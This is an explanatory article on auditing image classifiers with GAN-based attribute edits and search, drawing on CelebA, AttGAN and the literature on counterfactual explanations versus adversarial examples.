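# Auditing image classifiers with realistic adversarial examples from GANs and multi-objective evolutionary search

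## Background: classifiers, adversarial noise and generative networks

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as cats and dogs or male and female faces. One way to examine a trained classifier is to take a real picture, change something noticeable in it, such as the hair colour or a pair of glasses, and see which change makes the classifier give a different answer. *Plausible Counterfactuals* (Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser, 2020) automates this. A generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks that learns to produce artificial images, makes the edits. An evolutionary or swarm search algorithm then picks out the edits that move the classifier's answer furthest while altering the picture little and keeping it realistic.

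They held that people get to know an unfamiliar system by understanding "the hypothetical circumstances under which it fails", and they called their search for those circumstances an audit. They intended the results for users with no background in AI or statistics, who they thought get little out of the usual performance figures.

The 2020 paper tried the idea on one task, telling male faces from female ones. Del Ser, Barredo-Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez, Herrera and Holzinger (2022) described those findings as preliminary in *Exploring the Trade-off between Plausibility, Change Intensity and Adversarial Power* and extended the method to six classifiers, each with its own GAN. The classifiers again included one for faces, and the others covered footwear, handwritten digits, buildings, three-dimensional models of objects and the thousand categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than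 a million labelled photographs. In 2024 the same five researchers and Saranti published a journal article, *On generating trustworthy counterfactual explanations*. *Overlap Number of Balls Model-Agnostic CounterFactuals (ONB-MACF)* (2024), which presents a related method, cites that article.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital picture is a grid of numbers. The faces in the 2020 paper are 128 pixels high and 128 wide, with three numbers per pixel for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives each face as 49,152 numbers. The classifier is a convolutional network, which processes the picture in layers. Each convolutional layer slides small grids of weights across its input and records how strongly each patch matches them. Early layers tend to respond to edges and blobs of colour, and later layers to larger patterns built from these. Training adjusts the weights until the network's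 output agrees with the labels on the training pictures.

Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser used a classifier with five convolutional layers followed by two dense layers, in which each unit takes every output of the previous layer as input. The last layer has a single unit, whose raw output, the logit, can be any number. The sigmoid function converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the face belongs to the target class. For example, logits of −2, 0 and 2 become 0.12, 0.5 and 0.88. A classifier with more than two classes has one logit for each class, and the softmax function converts them to probabilities that add up to 1.

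These probabilities express how the trained weights respond to the pixels, and a network can assign 97% to a wrong answer.

The standard measure of a classifier is test accuracy, the share of correct answers on labelled pictures held back from training. Del Ser and colleagues reported 98% for their male/female classifier, measured on a fifth of a set of 900 pictures, or three or four mistakes in 180. Test accuracy measures how often the classifier is wrong on pictures of that kind, but not what the misclassified faces have in common. It can also overstate how well the classifier would do on other pictures. Held-back pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures and share its peculiarities, so if nearly everyone with glasses in the collection is a man, a classifier that relies on glasses will score well on both.

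In the founding papers, an audit starts with one real picture (the anchor image) and searches for changes to it that alter the classifier's answer. This reveals conditions under which the classifier fails, but not its failure rate, because finding one edited face that it gets wrong doesn't show how many similar faces will turn up in use. This sense of "audit" is also narrower than the one common in AI policy. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines audits as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by checking models and methods against set requirements. The GAN-based audits have no requirement for the classifier to pass.

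### Black-box access

An auditor with black-box access can feed pictures to the classifier and read its outputs, but cannot see the weights, training data or code. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines black-box access as access only to inputs, outputs and externally observable behaviour. Its typical case is an outside regulator or response team that arrives after an incident. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser assumed this minimum level of access for practical reasons. The GAN is trained without the classifier, and the search takes only logits from the classifier.

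Definitions differ on whether access to logits counts as black-box access. Casper and colleagues class access to sampling probabilities as "grey-box", meaning a partial view of the inner workings, and list attacks guided by these probabilities as impossible with black-box access alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), another study of what auditors need, likewise distinguishes access to log-probabilities from access to outputs. If a commercial service returns only the label "male", the search cannot detect that a change of hairstyle has lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.6. It gets useful feedback only when the label changes.

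The main advantage of auditing from outside is convenience. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that an auditor can query an AI system repeatedly, which is hard to do with, for instance, a firm's human hiring practices, and that the same procedure works whatever the system is made of. The drawback is that nobody can try every possible input. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors must rely on rules of thumb to choose inputs, and that their choices affect the findings. In a GAN-based audit, that choice depends largely on which features the generator can edit. If it can't edit hats, the audit will probably miss a weakness involving hats.

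### Noise that changes the label

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started with photographs that a network classified correctly. For each photograph *x*, they approximated the smallest change in pixel values, *r*, that would make the network give *x* + *r* a chosen wrong label *l* while keeping every pixel within its permitted range. They made AlexNet, a leading photograph classifier of the time, label a random selection of pictures "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps of brightness in an ordinary image file. They named such pictures adversarial examples.

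The pattern of the noise matters far more than its strength. In the same paper, a classifier still identified 51% of handwritten digits correctly under random noise strong enough to make them barely readable, while computed noise about sixteen times fainter reduced accuracy to zero.

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that adversarial noise works because deep networks behave much like linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and sums the products. If every input changes by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by ε × *m* × *n*, where *m* is the average size of a weight and *n* is the number of inputs. For a picture of 49,152 numbers, with an average weight of 0.01 and a change of 0.007, the sum grows by about 3.4. That is enough to raise a probability from 15%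 to 85%, although no single pixel changes visibly. They showed the effect on GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, with the same 0.007 change. A larger change of 0.25 to handwritten digits, which people could still read, made another network misclassify 89.4% of them with an average confidence of 97.6%. Their fast method for computing the noise requires the network's gradients (how the output responds to each pixel), so an auditor who can see only the outputs cannot use it.

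Image classifiers are still vulnerable to adversarial noise after a decade of attempts to fix the problem, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) indicates. Suppose a reviewer without technical training sees two pictures of a panda that look identical, one labelled correctly and the other incorrectly. The reviewer learns that the classifier can fail, but not which pictures of pandas to worry about or what to tell the people who will use the system.

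Amplifying the noise until it is visible seldom helps a reviewer interpret it. Goodfellow and colleagues studied a classifier that separates 3s from 7s and is simple enough that they could calculate the most damaging noise exactly. This noise raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, yet they noted that a human observer would not readily connect the pattern with 3s or 7s. However, *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that averaging the noise computed for several networks can bring out recognisable shapes, in one case a frog. The noise may therefore carry more meaning than it appears to, but a reviewer with a single classifier and a single noisy picture cannot extract it.

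Del Ser and colleagues objected instead that tests with imperceptible noise measure only resistance to an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. The developer of a face-recognition login also needs to know which ordinary faces will make the system fail when nobody is attacking it.

### Generative adversarial networks

To show a reviewer changes that have names, an auditor needs a supply of altered but convincing pictures. The tool for this comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. ("Adversarial" here refers to a contest between two networks, and has nothing to do with adversarial examples, although Goodfellow was lead author on both subjects in the same year.)

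The first network, the generator, takes a list of random numbers and turns it into an image. Before training, that image is meaningless. The second, the discriminator, takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data and not from the generator. Training alternates between the two. One step adjusts the discriminator on a mixture of real and generated images so that it separates them better. The next adjusts the generator so that its images score higher with the discriminator. Both steps act on the same quantity,

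E[log D(*x*)] + E[log(1 − D(G(*z*)))],

where *x* is a real image, *z* the list of random numbers, G(*z*) the generated image, D the discriminator's output and E an average over many cases. The discriminator's training pushes this quantity up and the generator's pushes it down. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the pair to counterfeiters and police, each side improving because the other does.

They also proved that, given unlimited capacity and ideal training, the generated images end up distributed exactly like the real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. Practical training carries no such guarantee. For example, a generator can collapse many different inputs into the same image. This is a concern for an audit because the search can never try a kind of face that the generator cannot make.

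The list of numbers *z* is the latent code. Nobody assigns its entries a meaning in advance, but training tends to arrange them so that similar codes give similar images. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved in a straight line from one code to another, the images along the way showed a 1 changing into a 5. In the face audits, the generator takes a list of nameable features to change and a code computed from a real photograph. According to *Image Generation Models* (2026), a history of the field, the discriminator is normally used only during training, and the generator alone produces images afterwards. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser instead kept the discriminator for their audits and used its output to score realism.

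### The data manifold

A short code can stand for a picture made of many thousands of numbers when the pictures differ in only a few ways. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022) illustrates this with photographs of one car, taken every five degrees around a circle. Each photograph consists of 110,592 numbers, but only the position of the camera changes from one to the next. If every possible photograph is a point in a space with 110,592 dimensions, the photographs of the car all lie along a single closed loop.

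The real images for a task lie on the data manifold, a small part of the space of all possible images. For faces, the manifold has more than one direction. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes movement along it as a change of expression or pose, and most other points in the space as meaningless noise. Even the point halfway between two good portraits is usually off the manifold, because blending them pixel by pixel gives an implausible mixture of both.

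In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated how many dimensions are needed to describe the variation among images in a dataset. Their estimates were between 26 and 43 for ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 numbers each, and between 9 and 26 for the celebrity faces in CelebA. To check their estimator, they generated dog images with a GAN, holding all but ten of the 128 entries in its latent code fixed, and got an estimate close to ten.

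The exact figures deserve little weight. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, show that estimators of this type greatly underestimate the true dimension when it is high, and they note that researchers still debate the manifold hypothesis. Brown (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, found that several separate manifolds describe common image collections better than one does. A rough picture is enough for the audits. Adversarial noise typically moves a photograph a very short distance, in a direction in which real photographs do not vary. A good GAN edit may move it much further, but along the manifold, so the result is still a face.

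### CelebA

The main example throughout the founding papers uses CelebA, a dataset that Liu, Luo and colleagues assembled at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and described in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014). According to MMLAB's official page, *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it contains 202,599 pictures of 10,177 celebrities, gathered from the internet and available for non-commercial research only. Every picture has forty yes-or-no labels, some for things anyone could check, such as eyeglasses, a hat or blond hair, and some for matters of opinion, such as "attractive", "young" and "big nose".

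Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser let the generator edit thirteen of the forty attributes: baldness, bangs, black hair, blond hair, brown hair, bushy eyebrows, glasses, gender, an open mouth, a moustache, the absence of a beard, pale skin and age. They say they kept the dataset's original split into training, validation and test pictures, but their figures (182,000, 637 and 17,363) do not match the roughly 160,000, 20,000 and 20,000 that Liu and colleagues describe.

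The CelebA labels also contain mistakes. A professional labelling company supplied them, and *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022), which describes itself as the first detailed analysis of their accuracy, found only one sentence on how the company did the work. A GAN trained on these labels learns "pale skin" or "young" as the company's annotators applied the terms, including their mistakes.

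## What a changed label means: error, explanation or correct answer

Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a man "male" and an edited version "female". The new label may be a mistake, or it may be correct because the edit went so far that the picture now shows a woman. In either case, it may help an auditor understand how the classifier assigns labels. Researchers call such pictures "adversarial examples" or "counterfactual explanations", and only the first term implies that the classifier has failed.

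### Two definitions

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use a refused loan as an example of an explanation. The applicant learns that the bank's system refused the loan because their income was £30,000, and that they would have got it with an income of £45,000. In general, a counterfactual explanation gives the values of the variables that led the system to return score *p*, and different values that would have led it to return *p*′ if everything else had stayed the same. Ideally, the two sets of values differ as little as possible.

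Neither score has to be right. Wachter and colleagues took the idea from philosophical work on belief, and mention a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" explains his belief, although star signs have no bearing on trustworthiness. A loan decision may have no right answer. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, point out that the bank's decision creates the outcome, so there is no independent fact to check it against. A photograph of a tennis ball, by contrast, has a correct label regardless of the classifier's output.

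An adversarial example requires such a fact. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, puts both ideas into one set of definitions. If f(*x*) is the classifier's answer for a picture *x*, then:

- an *alternative* to *x* is any picture *x*′ for which f(*x*′) differs from f(*x*);
- a *counterfactual* is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from *x*;
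- an *adversarial* is an alternative within a chosen distance ε of *x* for which f(*x*′) also differs from the true label of *x*′.

The true label here is the edited picture's label, and it may differ from the original picture's. A counterfactual explanation is a counterfactual presented so that a person can understand it.

Freiesleben distinguishes counterfactuals from adversarial examples by imagining a classifier that is never wrong. If someone edits a handwritten 3 until it becomes a 9, this classifier labels it "9". The edited digit is a counterfactual, and it shows where the classifier separates 3s from 9s. But the classifier has no adversarial examples, because an adversarial example must be misclassified.

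Freiesleben also sees a smaller difference, which is that distance from the original input matters more for explanations than for attacks. An attack still works if it changes more than it needs to, but an explanation with unnecessary changes misleads. Suppose a higher salary is enough to get a woman her loan, but the explanation also changes her gender to male. She will wrongly conclude that her gender counted against her.

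This matters for the GAN-based audits because they return a range of edits. Some barely change the classifier's output, but the search keeps them because they are small or look realistic. By Freiesleben's definitions, an edited face that keeps its old label is neither a counterfactual nor an adversarial example. A face that changes label after more editing than necessary is an alternative and may be an adversarial example, but it is not strictly a counterfactual.

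"Counterfactual" also has a third, causal meaning. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* defines a valid counterfactual image using a causal model, a graph with equations for how attributes affect one another. In such a model, making a face older might also require turning its hair grey. The counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues require no causal knowledge, and the founding papers on GAN-based audits do not use a causal model.

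### Why one search finds both

According to Freiesleben, much of the confusion comes from the fact that researchers find both kinds of picture by solving the same problem. They look for the *x*′ that minimises

d(*x*, *x*′) + λ · d′(f(*x*′), *y*),

where *y* is the answer they want from the classifier, d and d′ measure distances between pictures and between answers, and λ sets the balance between the two. The true label of *x*′ appears nowhere in the formula, so the search cannot distinguish a mistake from a correct answer.

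When the search can change individual pixels, it tends to find mistakes. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard gradient-based methods for making counterfactual images tend to return imperceptible noise. Freiesleben argues that because the data manifold is so small, the nearest image with a different label is likely to be of a kind the classifier never learned to handle.

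Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", as Browne and Swift report, but they saw two differences. They thought that adversarial methods spread tiny changes over many variables and that the results do not come from the space of real images. Browne and Swift reject both points, because changing a single pixel is often enough to make a network misclassify a picture, and adversarial pictures can still fool a network after someone prints and photographs them. In their view, the important difference is whether the changed quantity means something to a person, as income does but the redness of one pixel does not.

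That would favour audits that edit hair and glasses, but Freiesleben gives a counterexample. A loan applicant claims to own two more pets than they do, and the system approves the loan. The number of pets is an easy feature to understand, but the applicant has still tricked the system. So naming the edited features makes the result easier to understand but doesn't settle whether the classifier was wrong.

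Using a generative model does not separate explanations from adversarial examples either. In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared a method for each, both of which look for the smallest change to a latent code that alters the classifier's answer. They proved that the two methods have the same objective if they share a generator and an encoder and every feature is allowed to change. Their experiments used income, bail and credit records, not images. For neural networks trained on the bail and income records, ranking the features by how much each method changed them gave almost the same order (average rank correlations of 1.00 and 0.98, where 1 means an identical order).

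In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) use "adversarial" in another sense, for a change of answer that depends on accidents of one network's weights. To detect such cases, they train a second network to imitate the first and check whether the edited picture changes the second network's answer too. They tested this on a classifier that detects blond hair in CelebA, with edits from three earlier methods. Those methods use a diffusion model, another kind of image generator, to keep edits realistic. Between 20% and 48% of the changed answers did not carry over to the second network. Those edits reveal little about what the classifier has learned in general, even if they look convincing.

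### How the founding papers use the terms

The full title of the 2020 paper uses "plausible counterfactuals" and "realistic adversarial examples" for the same pictures. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser say they search for counterfactuals that the classifier could misclassify, such as a male face that it labels as female.

The wording changed in 2022, when Del Ser and colleagues wrote of "the hypothetical circumstances under which the output changes" instead of the circumstances in which a system fails. The 2020 paper describes one goal of the search as finding out whether the classifier fails to label the edited picture correctly. The 2022 paper calls the same goal adversarial power and defines it as the variability of the classifier's output. The later wording fits the calculation better, because in both papers the score depends on the classifier's output and has no term for what the edited picture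 now shows.

The shift is incomplete, however. Del Ser and colleagues still refer to misclassified faces, and they also describe edits that "turn actor Viggo Mortensen into a woman". If the edits literally did this, "female" would be the correct answer.

To claim a failure, an auditor must show that the classifier changed its answer while the correct answer stayed the same. The classifier's outputs in the founding papers are evidence that its answer changed, but the only evidence these papers offer that the correct answer stayed the same is the authors' own interpretation of the images.

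### Four edits to one face

The classifier might correctly label a dark-haired man with a beard "male", but change its answer to "female" after any one of these edits.

| Edit | Correct answer after the edit | Is the classifier wrong? | What a reviewer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible noise | Male | Yes | Nothing about which faces to worry about |
| Blond hair | Male | Yes | The answer depends on hair colour |
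| Beard removed | Male | Yes | The answer depends on the beard |
| Gender attribute changed | Female, if the edit works | No | The classifier responds to the difference it was built to detect |

The noise may satisfy the formal definition of a counterfactual, but it explains nothing to a person. The hair and beard edits are both errors and explanations, which was the goal of the founding papers. Few women have beards, so a classifier is right to treat a beard as strong evidence that someone is a man. But many men shave, so a classifier that labels a man "female" without his beard will often be wrong in ordinary use.

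With the gender edit, the worrying result would be an unchanged label. If the generator has produced a convincing woman and the classifier still labels the image "male", the classifier is wrong. A search that rewards changed labels scores such an image poorly on adversarial power and will probably discard it.

Whether an edit exposes an error depends on the task as well as on the edit. Darkening the hair should change the answer of the blond-hair classifier that Bender and colleagues examined. But they found that altering the male or female features of a face could also change its answer, and they took this as a sign that the classifier relies on something other than hair.

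### Could the search change the gender attribute?

The 2020 generator can make the gender edit, because gender is one of the thirteen attributes it can change. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser write that an extra term in the training loss forces the generator to keep the original picture's label. But the formula they print instead compares the attributes requested from the generator with those that a separate network detects in the finished picture, and penalises any mismatch. If the request is for a man, the term discourages a face that looks female, and vice versa.

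After training, the search for edits varies the attribute vector, a list of thirteen numbers, one for each editable feature. The paper does not state that the gender number stayed fixed. The search measures the size of an edit as the length of the change to this vector. If a complete change moves a number from 0 to 1 or back, changing gender has a length of 1, while turning black hair blond has a length of √2, or about 1.41, because it switches one attribute off and another on. So if the gender number was free to change, the search could have used this small edit to get a different answer from a gender classifier.

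The reported results do not show whether the search also changed the gender number. Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser found that the search repeatedly gave men blond hair, but it could have done so with the gender number fixed or while moving it part of the way. A partial change is the hardest to judge, since the face may end up somewhere between the two classes. Del Ser and colleagues said they would release the code for their 2022 experiments, and the code should show what their search could change.

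The experiment on handwritten digits raises the same question. Its generator takes random numbers and a variable that determines which digit it draws. If the search could alter that variable, it could replace a 4 with an 8, and a classifier that then answered "8" would be right.

An auditor can avoid the problem by not letting the search change the attribute that defines the task. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that methods for explaining decisions such as loan refusals generally limit how race, age and gender can change, because an applicant cannot act on them. In an audit of a gender classifier, the restriction would be meant to keep the correct answer the same. It might not be enough if the generator makes a face look more feminine whenever it adds blond hair.

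### Whose answer counts as correct

Even if the gender number stays fixed, the auditor needs to know the correct answer for the edited face. One standard is the gender of the person in the photograph. By that standard, dyeing a man's hair and shaving off his beard can never make "female" correct. Another standard is how viewers would classify the edited picture. A combination of edits could then change the correct answer, because most viewers may take the resulting face for a woman's.

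Mistakes in the CelebA labels can also reverse the result of an audit. If the annotators labeled the original picture of a woman as male and the classifier learned to predict that label, an edit that changes the prediction to "female" will look like a failure even though the new prediction is correct.

A more basic objection is that nobody can read gender from a face. A photograph does not show how a person identifies, and a dataset with only two gender labels has no correct label for someone who is neither a man nor a woman. On this view, the labels record what annotators assumed, and the classifier learns to reproduce their assumptions. Freiesleben's definitions allow for inputs that have no true label, either because even experts disagree about them or because they are unrealistic, and such inputs cannot be adversarial examples. Edited faces are especially hard to label, because once the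 generator has changed the gender attribute in a man's photograph, the face no longer belongs to anyone who could be asked their gender.

The usual reply is that an audit takes the task as the classifier's maker defined it. If the maker trained the classifier to reproduce the annotators' labels, the correct answer for an edited face is the label those annotators would have given it. An auditor can estimate that label by asking other people to label the picture.

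The auditor needs this reply to claim that the classifier made an error, but not to give a counterfactual explanation. Whether the answer changes to female when the hair turns blond doesn't depend on what one thinks about gender. With this reply, an error means only that the classifier departs from its maker's convention, so the audit can't criticize the convention itself. If the annotators went by hair when they were unsure about a face, a classifier that does the same makes no error by the maker's standard. The audit could show that the classifier relies on hair, but could not count that as a failure.

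## How a generator edits one attribute of a picture

An audit that changes a man's hair colour tests the effect of hair colour only if the generator leaves the rest of his face unchanged. The face audits in both founding papers use a generator called AttGAN. In *AttGAN*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2017) had to train it without examples of correct edits, because nobody has a large collection of photographs of the same people with and without beards, glasses and blond hair. They used three indirect tests of the generator's pictures instead.

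### The four networks in AttGAN

The *encoder* turns a photograph into a code. The version for faces of 128 by 128 pixels has five convolutional layers, each of which halves the height and width of its input. The code is a grid of 4 by 4 positions with 1,024 numbers at each, or 16,384 numbers, a third as many as in the photograph.

The *decoder* builds a picture from this code and an attribute vector, using five layers that each double the height and width. He and colleagues also connected layers of the encoder directly to matching layers of the decoder, so fine detail can bypass the code. The encoder and decoder together form the generator.

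The *attribute classifier* estimates the probability that a picture shows each of the thirteen attributes. It learns only from real photographs and their CelebA labels. It helps train the generator and is separate from the audited classifier.

The *discriminator* scores how real a picture looks. It shares its convolutional layers with the attribute classifier.

If *x* is a photograph with attributes *a*, and *b* is the list of attributes someone wants instead, then the edited picture is

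x̂(*b*) = Dec(Enc(*x*), *b*).

Putting the original attributes back in gives x̂(*a*), a rebuilt version of the photograph with no edit.

### Three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. The first one for the generator is the reconstruction loss,

L_rec = E[‖*x* − x̂(*a*)‖₁],

which adds up the absolute differences between the photograph and its rebuilt version, number by number, and averages the total over many photographs. In other words, if the request is to change nothing, the same face should come back. He and colleagues used absolute differences because squared ones tend to give blurrier pictures.

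The attribute loss checks whether the edited picture has the requested features:

L_att = E[Σᵢ −*b*ᵢ log Cᵢ(x̂(*b*)) − (1 − *b*ᵢ) log(1 − Cᵢ(x̂(*b*)))].

Here *i* runs over the thirteen attributes, and Cᵢ is the attribute classifier's probability for attribute *i*. If the request is for blond hair (*b*ᵢ = 1) and the classifier gives blond hair a probability of 0.9, this attribute adds 0.11 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.30. The sum includes the attributes that the edit should leave unchanged, so an edit that turns a man's hair blond but also makes him look female increases the gender term of the loss.

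The third is the adversarial loss,

L_adv = −E[D(x̂(*b*))],

which is small when the discriminator gives edited pictures high scores. The discriminator trains on the opposite goal, E[D(x̂(*b*))] − E[D(*x*)], which rewards it for scoring edited pictures low and real photographs high. Unlike the discriminator in the original GAN, this one does not output a probability. Its score can be any number, and a limit on how steeply the score may change from one picture to the next keeps training stable.

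The generator minimises 100 · L_rec + 10 · L_att + L_adv. The weights bring the three losses to roughly the same size.

He and colleagues removed each loss in turn to see what it contributed. Without the reconstruction loss, the requested attributes appeared but the person's identity changed. When they removed the attribute loss, the generator returned the original face, since no other loss required it to change anything.

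More surprisingly, without the adversarial loss the generator again returned the original face, with some noise, even though the attribute loss still applied. He and colleagues suggest that the generator had learned to make adversarial examples, adding noise that caused the attribute classifier to label the hair blond when it was not. They left the question to further work, but if they are right, an attribute editor needs a realism test even to make its edits visible.

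None of the losses directly compares an edited picture with the original. The generator is trained to keep a face intact only when it makes no edit. He et al. suggest that this ability carries over to editing because the two tasks are very similar and the same network learns both at once.

The founding papers reprint the three losses, but their formula for the reconstruction loss doesn't match their text. According to the text, the *rebuilt* photograph should resemble the original, but the formula subtracts the *edited* picture, x̂(*b*). Taken literally, this would penalise the generator for every visible change it was meant to make. It is almost certainly a misprint, because Del Ser and colleagues print the correct version a page later for generators without attributes. It could not have affected the face audits, since both used an AttGAN that was already trained.

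### One edit from vector to picture

For the 2020 audit, Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser loaded the published AttGAN weights and skipped the training step in their procedure. They trained the audited classifier separately and connected it to the generator afterwards, so the generator never learned from the classifier's outputs. Del Ser and colleagues increased this separation in 2022 by training each audited classifier on pictures that were not used to train its GAN.

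Barredo-Arrieta and Del Ser chose pictures of 128 by 128 pixels to save computing time. The published weights also limit the choice of size. An audit that scores realism with the discriminator needs both the generator and the discriminator, but the download page for He and colleagues' code, *AttGAN Tensorflow*, includes the discriminator only at 128 by 128 pixels, although it offers a generator for 384 by 384.

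Suppose the anchor image shows a young, dark-haired man with a beard, and the audit raises blond hair from 0 to 0.8.

| Attribute | Anchor image (*a*) | Edited image (*b*) |
|---|---|---|
| Bald | 0 | 0 |
| Bangs | 0 | 0 |
| Black hair | 1 | 1 |
| Blond hair | 0 | **0.8** |
| Brown hair | 0 | 0 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 0 | 0 |
| Eyeglasses | 0 | 0 |
| Gender (1 = male) | 1 | 1 |
| Mouth open | 0 | 0 |
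| Moustache | 0 | 0 |
| No beard | 0 | 0 |
| Pale skin | 0 | 0 |
| Age (1 = young) | 1 | 1 |

The encoder turns the photograph into a code of 16,384 numbers. It does this only once, because the code does not depend on the edit. The decoder then combines the code with the thirteen numbers in the last column to produce a new face. If the edit works, the hair is lighter and the beard, pose and background are unchanged. The audited classifier computes its probability for "male" from the new picture, and the discriminator computes a realism score. The size of the edit is the length of the change to the vector, 0.8. A search algorithm uses the probability, the realism score and the size of the edit to decide which vectors to try next.

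AttGAN was trained only with attribute values of 0 and 1, but He and colleagues found afterwards that values in between gave smooth, natural-looking transitions. The value 0.8 is therefore a point along a transition that the generator learned without being given intermediate values, and it does not mean that 80% of the hair is blond. The same value may look stronger on one face than on another. In the founding papers, the change to the vector can be any list of real numbers, with no upper limit, but He and colleagues demonstrated smooth transitions only between 0 and 1.

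The request in the example is also contradictory, because it specifies both black and blond hair. AttGAN would have trained on few such requests if few people in CelebA have both labels. Also lowering black hair to 0.2 would make the request more coherent, but it would lengthen the edit from 0.8 to 1.13. A search that favours short edits is therefore somewhat biased toward the contradictory request.

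### Attributes that change together

Editing one attribute can change others, as happened with VAE/GAN, an older face editor. It represents blond hair as the difference between the average code of faces with blond hair and the average code of faces without it. Most blond people in the training photographs are women, so this difference also contains much of what distinguishes women's faces from men's. When He and colleagues used it to give three men blond hair, all three came out looking like women. If an auditor tested a gender classifier with this editor, the classifier's answer would change to "female" whenever a man's hair turned blond. The auditor might report a bias even though the classifier had correctly recognised a woman.

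AttGAN is much better at this, because its attribute loss measures gender separately from hair. It could even put a moustache on a woman and leave her otherwise looking female, although its training data had few or no such faces. He and colleagues used another attribute classifier, which was right about 91% of the time on real photographs, to count how often a requested attribute appeared and how often the others changed by mistake. AttGAN made fewer unwanted changes than VAE/GAN. StarGAN, a competing model that appeared five days earlier, made slightly fewer still, although He and colleagues found its pictures less natural.

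But these measurements cover only the thirteen listed attributes, which do not include lipstick, make-up or hair length, so the attribute loss does not penalise AttGAN for changing those. Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* that the blond-hair label in CelebA tends to occur with the labels for heavy make-up, "attractive" and female. The adversarial loss may therefore encourage AttGAN to add make-up when it makes hair blond, since most blond people in the training data look that way. The 2022 audit gives a hint of this, as the edits that moved the classifier furthest towards "female" had *long* blond hair.

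A vector meant to change only hair colour may also change hair length and make-up, and any of these changes may have affected the classifier's output. This weakens the conclusion a reviewer can draw from the edit, so the reviewer has to check the picture itself for other differences.

Researchers have tried to limit such side effects in several ways. Zhang, Kan and colleagues (*Generative Adversarial Network with Spatial Attention for Face Attribute Editing*, 2018) observed that GAN editors inevitably altered parts of the picture unrelated to the attribute, so they added a mechanism that confines each edit to one region. That should keep a hair edit away from the lips, but it cannot separate hair colour from hair length, because both are in the same region. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (*Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, 2025) found that when a newer kind of generator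 added a smile, it sometimes removed the person's hair or glasses. They gave the generator four more labels (male, lipstick, bald and hat) and held these fixed during the edit. This works only for side effects that someone has noticed and labelled.

### What the list leaves out

The search can only combine attributes that the generator can edit. AttGAN has no lipstick attribute, so an audit that uses it cannot directly test whether a gender classifier relies on lipstick. If lipstick tends to appear along with blond hair, an auditor might find the problem but wrongly attribute it to the hair.

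He and colleagues chose the thirteen attributes because they have a strong visual effect and most had been used in earlier face editors, without considering what might mislead a classifier. Using all forty CelebA labels would help, but these also mainly describe the person, and a classifier may respond to the background, the lighting or the quality of the camera. Each additional attribute requires labels for many thousands of photographs and training a new generator.

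The attributes are also coarse. A single number for eyeglasses cannot distinguish sunglasses from thin frames, though the two may affect a face classifier very differently. He and colleagues built an extension that discovers styles within an attribute without labels, such as bangs swept to the left, to the right or down the middle. The founding papers do not mention using this extension.

AttGAN often does badly when an edit requires a large change, such as making someone with a full head of hair bald, even if the edit is on the list. If the classifier misclassifies such a picture, the cause may be damage from the failed edit rather than the baldness.

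### Generators without named attributes

Most kinds of pictures lack attribute labels like CelebA's. To audit a classifier that tells cathedrals from offices, Del Ser and colleagues used StyleGAN2, which turns a code into a picture and takes no attributes as input. For ImageNet they used BigGAN, which takes a code and the name of a class, so an auditor can specify a crab but not the darkness of its shell.

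With generators such as StyleGAN2, the search changes the latent code itself, where a single number may affect colour, shape and background at once. The search can still find pictures that change the classifier's answer, but the changes aren't labelled. With AttGAN, a reviewer can read off that blond hair went up by 0.8, whereas with StyleGAN2 the reviewer has to compare two pictures to find the difference. Del Ser and colleagues made heatmaps of the changed pixels to interpret their cathedral pictures.

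The size of an edit also becomes harder to interpret, because a step of length 1 in the code may barely alter one picture and transform another. Del Ser and colleagues mention that one could instead measure the change in the finished picture, for example with the structural similarity index, a standard measure of how alike two pictures look.

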